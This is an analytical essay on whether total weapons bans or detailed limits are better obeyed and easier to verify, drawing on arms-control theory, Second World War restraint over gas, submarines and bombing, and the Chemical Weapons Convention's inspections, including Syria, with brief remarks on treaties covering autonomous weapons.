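# Total Bans and Detailed Regulation of Weapons: Which Are Better Obeyed and Easier to Verify, and What Follows for AI

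## The claim that simple bans work better

In arms control, states agree to limit the weapons they develop, build, keep or use. Some agreements ban a weapon altogether, as the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines do. Others let states own or use a weapon within limits. New START, a 2010 treaty, capped the long-range nuclear warheads that the United States and Russia could deploy, and the older law of the sea let submarines sink merchant ships only after giving warning and taking the crew aboard. Those who want to restrain weapons that pick their own targets, or the most capable AI systems, now have to choose between a total ban and limits of this kind.

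A common view holds that an outright ban is the better choice. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Megan Lamberth, formerly of the same institution, argue that states at war have generally obeyed complete bans better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. They count the bans on landmines, cluster munitions, and chemical and biological weapons as successes, and the attempts to regulate aerial bombing and submarine warfare as failures. An earlier and longer version, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), makes the stronger claim that when a weapon is hard to aim at soldiers without also hitting civilians, restrictions have worked only when states banned it entirely.

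Lamberth and Scharre name a large exception. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed several nuclear treaties with intricate rules about which missiles each side could build, and these treaties restrained both countries for years. Their explanation is that only two governments had to agree, and that the rules covered building and deploying weapons in peacetime rather than using them in war. So their claim that simple bans work better is limited to wartime use and agreements among many states.

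Lamberth and Scharre's own account shows two further difficulties. First, it is hard to sort treaties into simple bans and complicated rules. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions open with an absolute prohibition but define the weapons in complicated terms, while the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which is on the list of complicated exceptions, banned a whole class of missile. Second, states tend to give up weapons they do not much need, and Lamberth and Scharre accept that arms control succeeds most often for weapons of modest military value. If states ban the less useful weapons and only regulate the more useful ones, bans will have the better record even if their simplicity does not help.

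### Terms, and how states check one another

A *categorical ban* forbids a weapon or activity in any quantity and under all circumstances. A *graduated regime* permits it within limits on number, technical standard, place or manner of use. A state legally bound by a treaty is a *state party* to it, and *compliance* means that the states parties keep the rule. States can comply without changing their behaviour, as a country with no submarines does with rules on submarine warfare. *Withdrawal* means leaving a treaty by its own procedure, usually after a period of notice. It is lawful, so a state that withdraws and then builds the weapon has not breached the treaty, though its neighbours may be no safer than if it had cheated.

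*Verification* means gathering and judging evidence about whether a state is keeping a rule. Lawrence Finkelstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace distinguished three purposes of inspection in *Arms inspection* (1962), written while Washington and Moscow were arguing over a ban on nuclear tests. In his account, inspection detects violations so that the victim can respond, deters them because a would-be cheat fears discovery, and reassures the parties when nothing is wrong. A system can serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

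Verification methods differ mainly in how far they intrude. They usually start with declarations, in which each state reports what it has and where, and later sends notifications when something moves or changes. Each side checks the other's declarations with its *national technical means*, the satellites, seismometers and other sensors it uses to watch from outside. Foreign or international inspectors then make *on-site inspections* to test what a state has declared or what others suspect it of hiding. The United States and Russia collect most of their information by national technical means, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), and since the 1980s their treaties have added data exchanges, notifications and inspections to confirm it. *Verification* (1985), a survey by the physicist Allan Krass for a Swedish peace institute,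 also includes sealed instruments and control posts on the other side's territory in its scale of methods. Total certainty is unobtainable, according to the book's preface, so governments have to ask how large an evasion would matter militarily. They also have to decide how much to reveal, since the openness that reassures a rival can expose weaknesses to it.

Many treaties have none of this machinery. One is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980, a framework treaty whose main text sets out its scope and how states join. The prohibitions are in separate protocols, of which a joining state must accept at least two. Protocol I bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, such as glass. Protocol II restricts mines and booby traps, and Protocol III restricts incendiary weapons. Protocol IV, added in 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people permanently,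 and Protocol V, added in 2003, deals with unexploded munitions left after a war. The CCW thus contains both categorical bans and graduated rules. It has no formal verification regime, as Scharre and Lamberth observe, and states parties must rely largely on what they can see for themselves.

### Coordination and accidents

Two enemies who would both be better off without some weapon still have to settle on the same rule, often without talking. The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked students where and when they would go to meet a stranger in New York if neither could contact the other beforehand. He told Region Focus (2005), the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that he wanted to learn whether people could coordinate without communicating. According to the American Economic Association, many students chose noon under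 the clock at Grand Central Station. The station has no special merit as a meeting place, but it stands out, and each person can expect the other to notice that. Schelling called such a solution a *focal point*.

Schelling applied the idea to poison gas, which the main powers in Europe kept off the battlefield in the Second World War. Many partial limits were conceivable, such as allowing gas only against soldiers, only for the defending side, or only after a warning, and some might have made military sense. But each invites the question of why the line should be there and not a little further on. The rule "no gas" also meant that neither side had to guess which partial limit the other had in mind, when a wrong first guess might have ended the chance of any limit.

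A limit other than zero can also be a focal point. Another of Schelling's examples is a river where a retreating army can make its stand without seeming ready to retreat again. Recognised borders work the same way, and the Korean War of 1950 to 1953 stayed within geographical limits that both sides could see. A rule about where or how to use a weapon can therefore serve as a focal point if it follows a line that both sides already notice.

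The political scientist James Morrow made the same point in terms of game theory, in draft chapters on the laws of war that he presented at a New York University seminar, IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009). He argues that a pattern of restraint lasts when each side's conduct is its best reply to the other's and both sides expect the other to continue. Morrow calls this shared expectation a common conjecture, and he regards a ratified treaty as the public record of one. A simple rule helps create the shared expectation but does little to make restraint each side's best reply. If a weapon would win the war, one side may still break the ban even when both understand it perfectly.

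In war, restraint remains a best reply mostly because of *reciprocity*, meaning that each side keeps the rule because the other does and answers breaches in kind. Lamberth and Scharre take this from Morrow's statistical study of twentieth-century wars, and the diplomatic record is consistent with it. Before ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the protocol would no longer bind them if others broke it.

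Reciprocity is fragile where there is *noise*, meaning accidental or unauthorised breaches that the other side can mistake for deliberate ones. Britain and Germany began the Second World War sparing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler launched the Blitz, and the mutual restraint ended.

Accidents can quickly end an understanding between enemies. Suppose that each of two enemies has a 3% chance every month of an accident that the other reads as deliberate, and that one such accident ends the restraint. The chance that the restraint lasts a year is 0.97^24, or about 48%. If the monthly chance is 0.3%, the restraint has about a 93% chance of lasting the year. A rule such as "bomb only military targets" is closer to the first case, because a crew on a permitted mission, carrying permitted bombs,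 can break it through bad navigation. Crews are far less likely to drop gas by accident if no gas has left the depot. This lower risk of accidents is the practical value of a *bright line*, a rule whose breach anyone can recognise from the act or object itself, without weighing circumstances. A bright line helps most when it is also far from what soldiers do every day.

### Clarity, stigma and the case for looser rules

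Retaliation may not be the only reason states obey rules. In *Legitimacy in the International System* (1988), the international lawyer Thomas Franck asked why states obey international rules when so little coercion stands behind them. He argued that states feel drawn to comply with rules they regard as legitimate, and he traced legitimacy to four properties: the ritual and pedigree that give a rule authority, its consistent application, its place within a wider body of law, and its *determinacy*, the ability of its text to convey a clear message. Franck's *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* explains why determinacy should matter to compliance. Few governments want others to see them break an acknowledged rule, so they look for a reading of the rule that permits what they want to do. A vague text allows such a reading, but a clear one forces the government to obey or be seen to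 disobey.

Franck's best illustration is the case Nicaragua brought against the United States at the International Court of Justice in the 1980s, partly over the mining of its harbours. The United States had earlier reserved the right to keep out of the court any dispute that it determined to be domestic. Invoking that reservation would have ended the case, but American lawyers never did so, even though they tried several other defences and lost on all of them. Franck thinks the word "domestic" was too clear, since no lawyer wanted to stand up and call an attack on another country's harbours a domestic matter. This is a single episode, and the lawyers may have had other reasons, but it shows how a plain word can bind a government that has kept the power to interpret it.

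Absolute wording may also attach a stigma to the weapon. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that the drafters of the landmine and cluster munition treaties understood this. In both treaties, states promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon, but the detailed provisions contain the exceptions that states needed before they would sign. If Scharre and Lamberth are right, armies follow a detailed rule that the public remembers as a simple ban.

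Another of Franck's examples complicates the case for bans. A 1958 convention placed the outer edge of a coastal state's continental shelf at a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that as far as anyone could exploit the seabed. In Franck's view this short definition established hardly any rule, because the edge moved as technology improved. The 1982 replacement is much longer, with provisions on the thickness of sediment and a maximum distance measured from a depth line of 2,500 metres, but Franck judges it far more determinate. A simple rule is therefore not always a clear one, and a limit of 100 missiles is as clear as a limit of none. Determinacy is a reason to prefer a ban only where the ban is the clearer rule.

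Lawyers also have a general argument against clear lines, usually framed as a choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit, settles in advance what people may do. A standard, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, sets an aim and leaves people to judge each case as it arises. The laws of war use standards too, such as the ban on attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The argument for standards is that every line drawn in advance falls in the wrong place for some cases. A rule is under-inclusive when it allows conduct it was meant to stop, and over-inclusive when it forbids conduct that nobody minds. An adversary who knows the rule also knows exactly how far they can go.

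The 1899 Hague declarations show that a simple ban can be too narrow or too broad. One banned gas only when it came from projectiles, so Germany could release chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915 without violating its wording. Another banned expanding bullets in war, though police forces now use them widely, partly because they are less likely to pass through one person and hit another. Franck accepts that simple rules have such faults, noting that the vague 1958 shelf rule could at least adapt to new technology and that judges and juries often soften a rigid rule when it would produce an unjust result.

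Those remedies need a judge, however, and armies at war seldom have one they both trust. Each side interprets the standard for itself and judges the enemy's conduct by that interpretation. A test of reasonableness that works tolerably in a traffic court therefore gives each side room to excuse itself and accuse the other. The case for standards is strongest where a trusted body can apply them.

### Detection

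Finkelstein argued in 1962 that total bans are easier to verify because inspectors need not tell permitted items from forbidden ones, and because finding a few items is clear evidence of a violation only when the agreement allows none. He also noted that observers can verify a promise to destroy a fixed number of tanks by watching the destruction, but to verify a promise to stay below a certain level, they have to know what remains. In *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, Fetter and Garwin (1989) argued that a complete ban also ends the lawful training, testing and repair that could serve as cover for illegal weapons or prepare a sudden break-out from the treaty.

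Under a total ban, a single sighting proves a breach. Suppose that a state hides ten missiles, and that each has a 5% chance per year of being seen by the other side, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is seen within a year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Over five years the chance passes 90%.

Now suppose that the treaty allows 100 missiles and the state has 110. The same sensors spot five or six missiles in an average year, but each could be one of the 100 allowed, so the sightings don't prove a violation. To prove the excess by counting, the other side would have to see at least 101 different missiles at once. For a 40% chance of doing so, it would need to spot about nine in ten of the country's missiles at the same moment. The state therefore runs almost no risk of being caught under the ceiling, though it would run a serious risk under the ban.

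Fetter and Garwin proposed a way round this. The monitoring side makes exactly as many tags as the treaty allows missiles, in a form that the other side cannot copy or transfer, and attaches one to each lawful missile. The ceiling then becomes a ban on untagged missiles, so finding one proves a breach. The 40% figure applies again, provided that whoever sees the missile can also check for the tag. In their worked example, a state hides 100 untagged missiles in an agreed deployment area. Each inspection covers 1% of the area and has a one-in-five chance of finding each missile in that part. Four inspections a year give an 80% chance of discovery within two years, however many missiles the treaty permits. With only ten hidden missiles, the same schedule gives a chance of about 15%.

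Inspection is easier when each item can be judged alone, without knowing the total. A ban often makes this possible, and so can tagging the permitted weapons under a ceiling. But an army under a tagged ceiling can train openly with its lawful tanks or missiles while hiding an untagged stock until war is near, whereas an army under a ban has nothing lawful to train with. Successful evasion, however, brings a greater advantage under a ban. Ten hidden missiles add little to a force of a hundred, but they are a monopoly against a rival that has none. A ban therefore needs more certainty than a ceiling does, even though it makes proof easier.

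Sometimes an inspector cannot judge compliance with a ban from the item alone either, usually because the item is *dual-use*. It has legitimate civilian and military purposes, or lawful and forbidden versions that look the same, so possession alone does not prove a violation. Fetter and Garwin noted that nuclear and conventional cruise missiles were almost indistinguishable, so seeing one would do little to show whether a ban on the nuclear kind had been broken. Tags do not help if the definition is loose, because the host can claim that an untagged armed man in uniform is a customs officer, not a soldier. Finkelstein saw the same problem with a total ban on nuclear delivery vehicles, since the parties could dispute whether it covered components, launching pads, missile research or crew training.

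The problem is especially severe with software. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a weapon that chooses its own targets may look just like one that does not, and that a state can change the program after the inspectors leave. A rule of "no AI" would not work as "no gas" did, because people disagree about what counts as AI. Lamberth and Scharre suggest prohibiting a broader category that outsiders can recognise. For example, a treaty could forbid all small armed drones when the real worry is swarms of autonomous ones. For the same reason, several Cold War treaties limited or banned classes of missile whatever warhead they carried. Under such rules, states deliberately give up some weapons that worried nobody in exchange for easier checking.

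### Judging a treaty's record

A treaty's value as evidence for or against the claim depends on several facts, the most basic being which states joined. A ban can have no recorded violations because the states that make and use the weapon stayed outside it, and Scharre and Lamberth cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof for the view that such a ban is hard to call a success. Breaches by states that were bound count directly against the rule. Withdrawals should be counted separately, because a state that withdraws has acted lawfully and a treaty can lose its most important members without a single violation.

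It also matters how the breaches were discovered. If inspectors working under the treaty found them, the verification system worked, but if a foreign intelligence service, a defector or a reporter did, the form of the rule may have had little to do with the discovery. The last thing to consider is how well the alternative rule worked for the same weapon or a similar one. Without that comparison, good compliance with a ban or poor compliance with a limit may only reflect how much states wanted the weapon. Landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear tests offer the closest comparisons, because states negotiated both a partial rule and a total ban for each.

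## Poison gas, submarines and city bombing, 1899 to 1945

Lamberth and Scharre base their contrast between bans and partial rules largely on the two world wars, and on three rules in particular. The 1925 Geneva Protocol prohibited the use of poison gas. A naval agreement of 1930, which the main powers reaffirmed in 1936, let submarines sink merchant ships only after making the people on board safe. The 1907 Hague Regulations, a code for war on land, forbade the bombardment of undefended towns. When Britain and Germany went to war in September 1939, both wanted all three limits to hold. Within a year their submarines were sinking merchant ships without warning and their air forces were bombing each other's cities, but neither country attacked the other with gas at any point in the war.

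Poison gas, submarine warfare and city bombing make an unusually close comparison. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, points out that all three cases come from a single conflict, so differences in what was at stake cannot explain the different outcomes. Governments had condemned all three between the wars and thought all three militarily significant.

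### The first gas rule

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* therefore did not cover gas released in any other way, and arguably did not cover shells that scattered steel fragments as well as gas. It applied only in wars between its parties, and lapsed as soon as any other state joined the fighting. The United States had refused to sign, so the declaration would in any case have lapsed when the Americans entered the First World War in 1917.

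The narrow wording of the 1899 Hague declaration on gas let Germany claim that its chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915 was lawful because the gas came from cylinders rather than shells. The argument was weak, since the regulations on land warfare from the same conference prohibited poison in general. The Red Cross notes to the *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* treat the promise about gas as one application of that older rule. Britain and France answered with cylinders of their own as soon as they had them, according to Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, and in February 1916 France became the first to break the explicit ban on gas shells.

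It is hard to say whether this episode favors total bans or detailed regulation. The declaration was a total ban, but only on one way of delivering gas. If it counts as a ban, it failed in the first year of the war. Morrow draws a different lesson, that detailed and specific treaties leave less room for self-serving readings. Here, though, the drafters needed a wider prohibition more than they needed extra detail.

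### The Geneva Protocol and a war without gas

The 1925 protocol closed the gap by prohibiting the use in war of poisonous gases and all similar liquids, materials and devices, however they reach the enemy. It did not stop states from making or storing gas. Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted it only towards other parties and reserved the right to stop observing it if an enemy broke it. For them it was a promise not to use gas first, which is a simple rule but not strictly a categorical ban, because it permits gas in reply.

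Britain and Germany exchanged pledges along these lines at the outbreak of war. Both expected gas warfare and prepared for it, and several incidents could have started it:

- In September 1939 Polish troops used mustard gas while defending a bridge at Jaslo, and several German soldiers died or suffered injuries. The German command assumed that the Polish leadership had not ordered it. General Halder, the army's chief of staff, stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
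- In the summer of 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve of their soldiers had mustard gas wounds. They decided that the evidence was insufficient.
- In December 1943 German bombs hit the *John Harvey*, an American supply ship at Bari in Italy that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The gas spread through the harbour and drifted over the town. Legro puts the dead at some 1,000 civilians, as well as soldiers, many of them victims of the contaminated air and water. The Allies at first hid the cause, then prepared a statement that they would not use gas unless the enemy did.
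- At Anzio a German shell released gas from an Allied depot towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his opponent that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

So keeping gas in the depot did not prevent every accident. The restraint lasted because commanders on both sides chose to treat each incident as a mistake or ignore it.

States did not show the same restraint towards enemies who could not retaliate with gas. Italy, a party to the protocol, dropped mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and civilians in 1935 and 1936, although Ethiopia had also joined. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas repeatedly in China but made no comparable use of it against Britain or the United States. Legro found that British officials preferred not to notice such attacks. When they heard in late 1940 that Italy was preparing to use gas in Ethiopia, the War Office ordered that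 any use should not be publicised. By 1942 reports left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, but the army feared that a response would lead Japan to use it in India. In 1944, when India was no longer in danger, the chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. Breaches of this rule were easy to recognise, but recognising them did not oblige any government to act.

### Submarines

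The submarine rules, which the main powers first drafted at Washington in 1922, held submarines to the older law for surface warships. A captain could stop and search an enemy merchant ship, but could not sink it until its crew was in a place of safety. Lifeboats counted only if calm weather, nearby land or another ship made them safe. A merchant ship lost this protection if it persistently refused to stop or actively resisted.

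A submarine captain who obeyed the rules had to give up the concealment that made the boat useful. He had to surface to order a ship to stop, which left his boat visible and fragile, since one shell through the hull could prevent it from diving again. He might have to send men across to examine the ship's papers while its radio operator reported the position to warships and aircraft. A freighter with a single gun could win a fight at this point, and one without a gun could try to ram. If the ship proved to be a lawful target, the captain could not fire until its crew was safe, and he had hardly any room to take them aboard. He could not follow this procedure at all against a convoy with escorts.

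For example, on 12 December 1939 the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* about 2,000 yards away, an easy shot from under water. The captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop. A German aircraft then chased the submarine off, and the *Bremen* escaped.

Germany also began with restraint. Its unrestricted sinkings had helped bring the United States into the previous war, and Hitler wanted to avoid a repetition. The navy ordered its U-boats to obey the rules and repeated the order by radio on 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war. That evening the submarine U-30 torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* off Ireland, and 112 people died. Its captain, Joseph Lemp, said he had taken the liner for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. According to Legro, the liner had its lights on and was not zigzagging, and the evening was clear.

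Britain called the sinking deliberate and introduced defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the rules. German submariners cited those measures when they asked for permission to attack more freely. By October 1939 Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction, and by the spring of 1940 Britain was doing the same to German ones. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. After the war the Nuremberg tribunal found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded the U-boats, had violated the rules. It did not base his sentence on those violations, in part because the British and American navies had fought in much the same way.

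### Bombing

States once tried a total ban on bombing from the air. In *Declaration (IV,1)*, the Hague conference of 1899 banned for five years the dropping of bombs from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar nature". Britain and the United States accepted its renewal in 1907, but France, Germany and Russia did not. The ban therefore never bound the main enemies of either world war, although its wording was as plain as "no gas".

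The remaining rule, in the 1907 regulations, forbade bombarding undefended towns. The word "undefended" made sense for an army on the ground, which could walk into a town without defenders and so had no reason to shell it. An aircraft, however, can reach a city hundreds of miles behind the front. If anti-aircraft guns or a garrison make that city defended, nearly every large city in a country at war is a lawful target. Historians still disagree about whether Warsaw and Rotterdam were defended when Germany bombed them in 1939 and 1940.

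Governments knew the rule was poor. In 1938 a British committee considered giving up the naval blockade, Britain's strongest weapon at sea, in exchange for limits on air warfare, but no treaty followed. On 1 September 1939 President Roosevelt asked the belligerents to promise that they would under no circumstances bomb civilians or unfortified cities from the air, provided their opponents did the same. Britain, France and Germany agreed. Much like the gas rule, the pledge was an absolute prohibition that depended on reciprocity.

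The restraint on bombing cities lasted about nine months. In Legro's chronology, British bombers attacked the German town of Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May 1940, possibly by mistake, and the British government formally approved a bombing offensive on 15 May. Germany did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly thought that someone on the British side had lost his head in the Battle of France. This chronology makes the stray German raid on London in August 1940 less important than it is in the usual account, which Lamberth and Scharre follow and in which that raid ended the restraint.

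On the night of 24 August 1940, twelve German bombers overshot their targets, aircraft factories and oil refineries some twenty miles east of London, and bombed the city, killing four people. This broke Hitler's orders, and the crews were sent to the infantry as punishment. Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next day, and the Blitz followed in September.

Legro suspects that Churchill was looking for an excuse. The raid was too small to look like a deliberate change of policy, and Churchill had already asked in July for plans to bomb Berlin from 1 September. Britain may also have known from intercepted messages that Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, although that claim rests on one uncorroborated interview. If Legro is right, the accident affected the timing of the escalation more than the decision itself.

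### Why gas was different

The simplicity of the gas rule probably helped compliance. A U-boat captain had to tell a liner from an armed cruiser, and a bomber crew had to find a factory in the dark, but nobody had to identify a target to know whether a shell contained gas. However, breaches of the 1940 limit on bombing capital cities were just as easy to recognise, and that limit collapsed. Confusion about the rules was not why Lemp sank the *Athenia*, and Italy broke the gas rule on a large scale even though it was the clearest of the three.

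A second explanation is that gas had little military value. It slowed an army's own advance, burdened its supply lines and worked badly with the fast armoured attacks Germany planned. But officers at the time still thought it could be useful. After trials in December 1939 the British army called it a weapon of great potential value, and British planners thought in 1944 that it might break a stalled front in Italy or France. The head of Germany's chemical troops believed that surprise would give the attacker a clear advantage.

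Morrow's game-theoretic model combines military value with the fear of retaliation. Suppose that breaking a rule raises a state's chance of winning the next battle by *p* and brings losses of *c*, including those from the enemy's reply. If winning that battle rather than losing it is worth *G* to the state, the state breaks the rule when *p* × *G* is greater than *c*. For Germany, submarine warfare had a large *p*, because Britain depended on imports, and a small *c*, because the Royal Navy had already stopped much of Germany's own sea trade. Gas was less useful to either side, since both had masks and could reply. When Italy used gas against Ethiopia, its losses from a reply were close to zero.

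This fits the broad pattern well but the timing less well. Under the model, a state that gains from breaking a rule should break it on the first day. Germany waited some weeks, partly because it had only 26 ocean-going U-boats when Dönitz thought he needed 300, and partly because Hitler feared the political consequences. Fear of retaliation also explains little about why Germany did not use gas in the spring of 1945, when it was collapsing and had much less to lose. It moved its stocks instead, so that they would not give the Allies a pretext.

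Legro's explanation is military culture, meaning an armed service's settled beliefs about the right way to fight. The U-boat arm trained its captains to attack trade aggressively, and Lemp acted as his training had prepared him to. The Royal Navy thought submarines should hunt warships, and in its first submarine accident of the war, one British submarine sank another. The Royal Air Force believed that bombing could break an enemy's morale, so it pressed for escalation. The Luftwaffe existed mainly to support the army, which helps explain why it ignored the first British raids. Neither country's army liked gas, so each played down incidents that it might have used to justify retaliation.

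Legro tested this account on seven episodes, and it predicted the outcome of all seven. A theory that large military organisations tend to escalate got three right. Theories based on the confusion of battle and on fear of a surprise attack got two each, with one case unclear. This is limited evidence, because the episodes involve only two countries and Legro judged both the cultures and the outcomes. The test also concerned accidents, so it did not compare the effect of culture with that of clear rules or of deliberate restraint from fear of retaliation.

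In *Assessing Variation across Issues*, Morrow (2014) replies that military culture does matter, but that law shapes how such practices arise and how they work in wartime. Legro's evidence gives this some support. The captain of the *Salmon* reported that he had felt bound by international law, and that when the war began the navy had stressed to its submarine commanders that they must obey it strictly. German captains had received similar orders, but their training had not prepared them to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones.

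Morrow also offers a reason why gas was easier to control that has little to do with the wording of the rule. Soldiers can use gas only if their superiors issue it, whereas ship captains and other junior officers can break the rules on submarines and bombing with the weapons they already carry. This helps explain why no junior officer began a gas war the way Lemp broke the submarine rules. It cannot explain the British raid on Berlin or the Italian gas attacks in Ethiopia, because both were ordered from the top.

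## Chemical and biological weapons: one ban with inspectors, one without

The 1925 Geneva Protocol let states make and store poison gas, and the largest military powers did so for decades after the Second World War. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its parties to develop, produce or keep biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, forbids its parties to develop, produce, keep or use chemical weapons. It also created an inspectorate in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), with a staff of several hundred. The biological treaty has no inspectors, only a support office of a few people in Geneva. Comparing the two treaties gives some idea of what inspection adds to a ban, although they also differ in what there is to inspect.

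### A weapon defined by its purpose

A ban on chemical weapons cannot cover every toxic chemical, because many have peaceful uses. Manufacturers use phosgene to make plastics and hydrogen cyanide to make nylon, and waterworks use chlorine to kill bacteria. Armies used all three as weapons in the First World War. The drafters therefore defined a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for making one, unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the *general-purpose criterion*. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against gas (such as testing masks), and law enforcement.

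The criterion closes the kind of loophole that Germany used at Ypres in 1915. It also covers poisons that nobody had thought of when the treaty was written. In February 2026 five European governments announced that epibatidine, a toxin found naturally in a South American frog, had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024. Russia rejects the accusation. The convention's lists do not include epibatidine, but the head of the inspectorate replied in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

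Because of this breadth, possessing a chemical no longer shows by itself whether the ban has been broken. A tank of phosgene is lawful at a plastics factory but counts as a weapon at an artillery depot, and an inspector who sees only the tank cannot tell which it is. The rule against using gas in war remains easy to apply, because a shell full of phosgene has no peaceful use.

### Schedules and inspections

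The drafters added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, and a set of thresholds to give inspectors something they could measure. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with almost no use except as weapons. A state may hold up to one tonne of them in total for research, medicine or protection, so the ban includes a numerical limit on nerve agents. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with modest commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk. A fourth group covers plants that make other organic chemicals and could switch to making weapons. The inspection figures in the table come from the same OPCW statement.

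| Group | Examples | A site must declare itself above (per year) | Inspectors may visit above (per year) | Visits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protection | Every declared site | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | BZ, an incapacitating agent; PFIB, a toxic gas; thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | 1 kg of BZ; 100 kg of other toxic chemicals; 1 tonne of ingredients | 10 kg; 1 tonne; 10 tonnes | 49 |
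| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, chloropicrin | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes in all, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 130 |

Some visits are also more intrusive than others. A Schedule 2 plant gets 48 hours' notice of an inspection that can last four days, and inspectors sometimes take samples there. A Schedule 3 plant gets five days' notice of a visit that normally lasts one day.

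The ban on chemical weapons is total, but its inspections are graduated. Inspectors concentrate on the plants where a breach would be easiest and leave most of the world's chemical industry alone. States have declared roughly 4,000 plants in the last group, and at the 2025 rate each would be inspected about once in thirty years on average. Chlorine is on no schedule because industry makes tens of millions of tonnes of it a year, and the declarations largely leave it out.

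The convention provides the *challenge inspection* for suspected violations that routine visits would miss. Any state party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place on another party's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. Only the 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection, by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Under rules known as managed access, the host can shroud equipment and negotiate over which rooms inspectors enter. It must still let them inside the perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

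No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the treaty's strongest tool is untested. The United States has repeatedly accused other parties of violations in its annual arms control reports without requesting one. Governments have not fully explained why, but the likely reasons are fairly easy to see. A request reveals part of what the accuser's intelligence services know. Notice and travel time add to the 108 hours, which gives a cheat several days to move a small stock, and a search that found nothing would help to clear a guilty state. The accused state could also request an inspection in return.

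### What the inspectors achieved

The convention's largest success is the destruction of the stocks that states declared. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. Inspectors watched the destruction, and the United States destroyed its last declared munition, a rocket filled with sarin, in July 2023. Russia missed the final deadline of April 2012 by five years and the United States missed it by eleven, but the other parties let them continue under supervision.

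In 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop producing chemical weapons and cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each. The agreement never took effect, and the total ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention overtook it. This is only weak evidence in favour of bans, because both governments had already decided that they had little use for most of their chemical weapons, and the 1990 agreement helped prepare the way for the convention.

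Inspectors can confirm that a declared stock has been destroyed more easily than they can prove that nothing else remains. Britain concluded that Russia was behind the 2018 nerve agent attack on a former Russian intelligence officer in Salisbury, England. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, one of a family known as Novichok. Russia, which denies responsibility, had finished destroying its declared stock six months earlier and had declared no Novichok agents. An assassin needs a few grams at most, which is far below the thresholds inspectors use and too little to find by accounting for tonnes of material.

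Some declared weapons are still in the ground. Japan left chemical munitions in China at the end of the Second World War, and by the end of January 2026 the two countries had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 declared items.

### Syria

Syria joined the convention in September 2013, a few weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed some 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It joined under an American threat of air strikes and a deal that Russia helped broker. The government of Bashar al-Assad declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. Ships took the chemicals out of the country in 2014, and the inspectorate later verified that all the chemicals and facilities had been destroyed.

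The inspectors doubted the declaration almost from the start. Since 2014 they have raised 26 issues about it, and by May 2026 they had resolved seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The rest involve large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared. The attacks continued as well. In April 2017 sarin killed civilians at Khan Shaykhun, and government helicopters dropped chlorine cylinders on rebel-held towns.

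Whether the inspectorate could name those responsible for attacks was a separate dispute. The convention gave it no explicit power to do so. A joint investigation with the United Nations blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, but it ended in November 2017 when Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018 the states parties voted to create their own Investigation and Identification Team. In its first report, in April 2020, the team found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin twice and chlorine once at Ltamenah in March 2017. In its fifth report, in January 2026, it also attributed a 2016 chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita to the air force, bringing its total to seven incidents, six attributed to the government and one to the armed group Islamic State.

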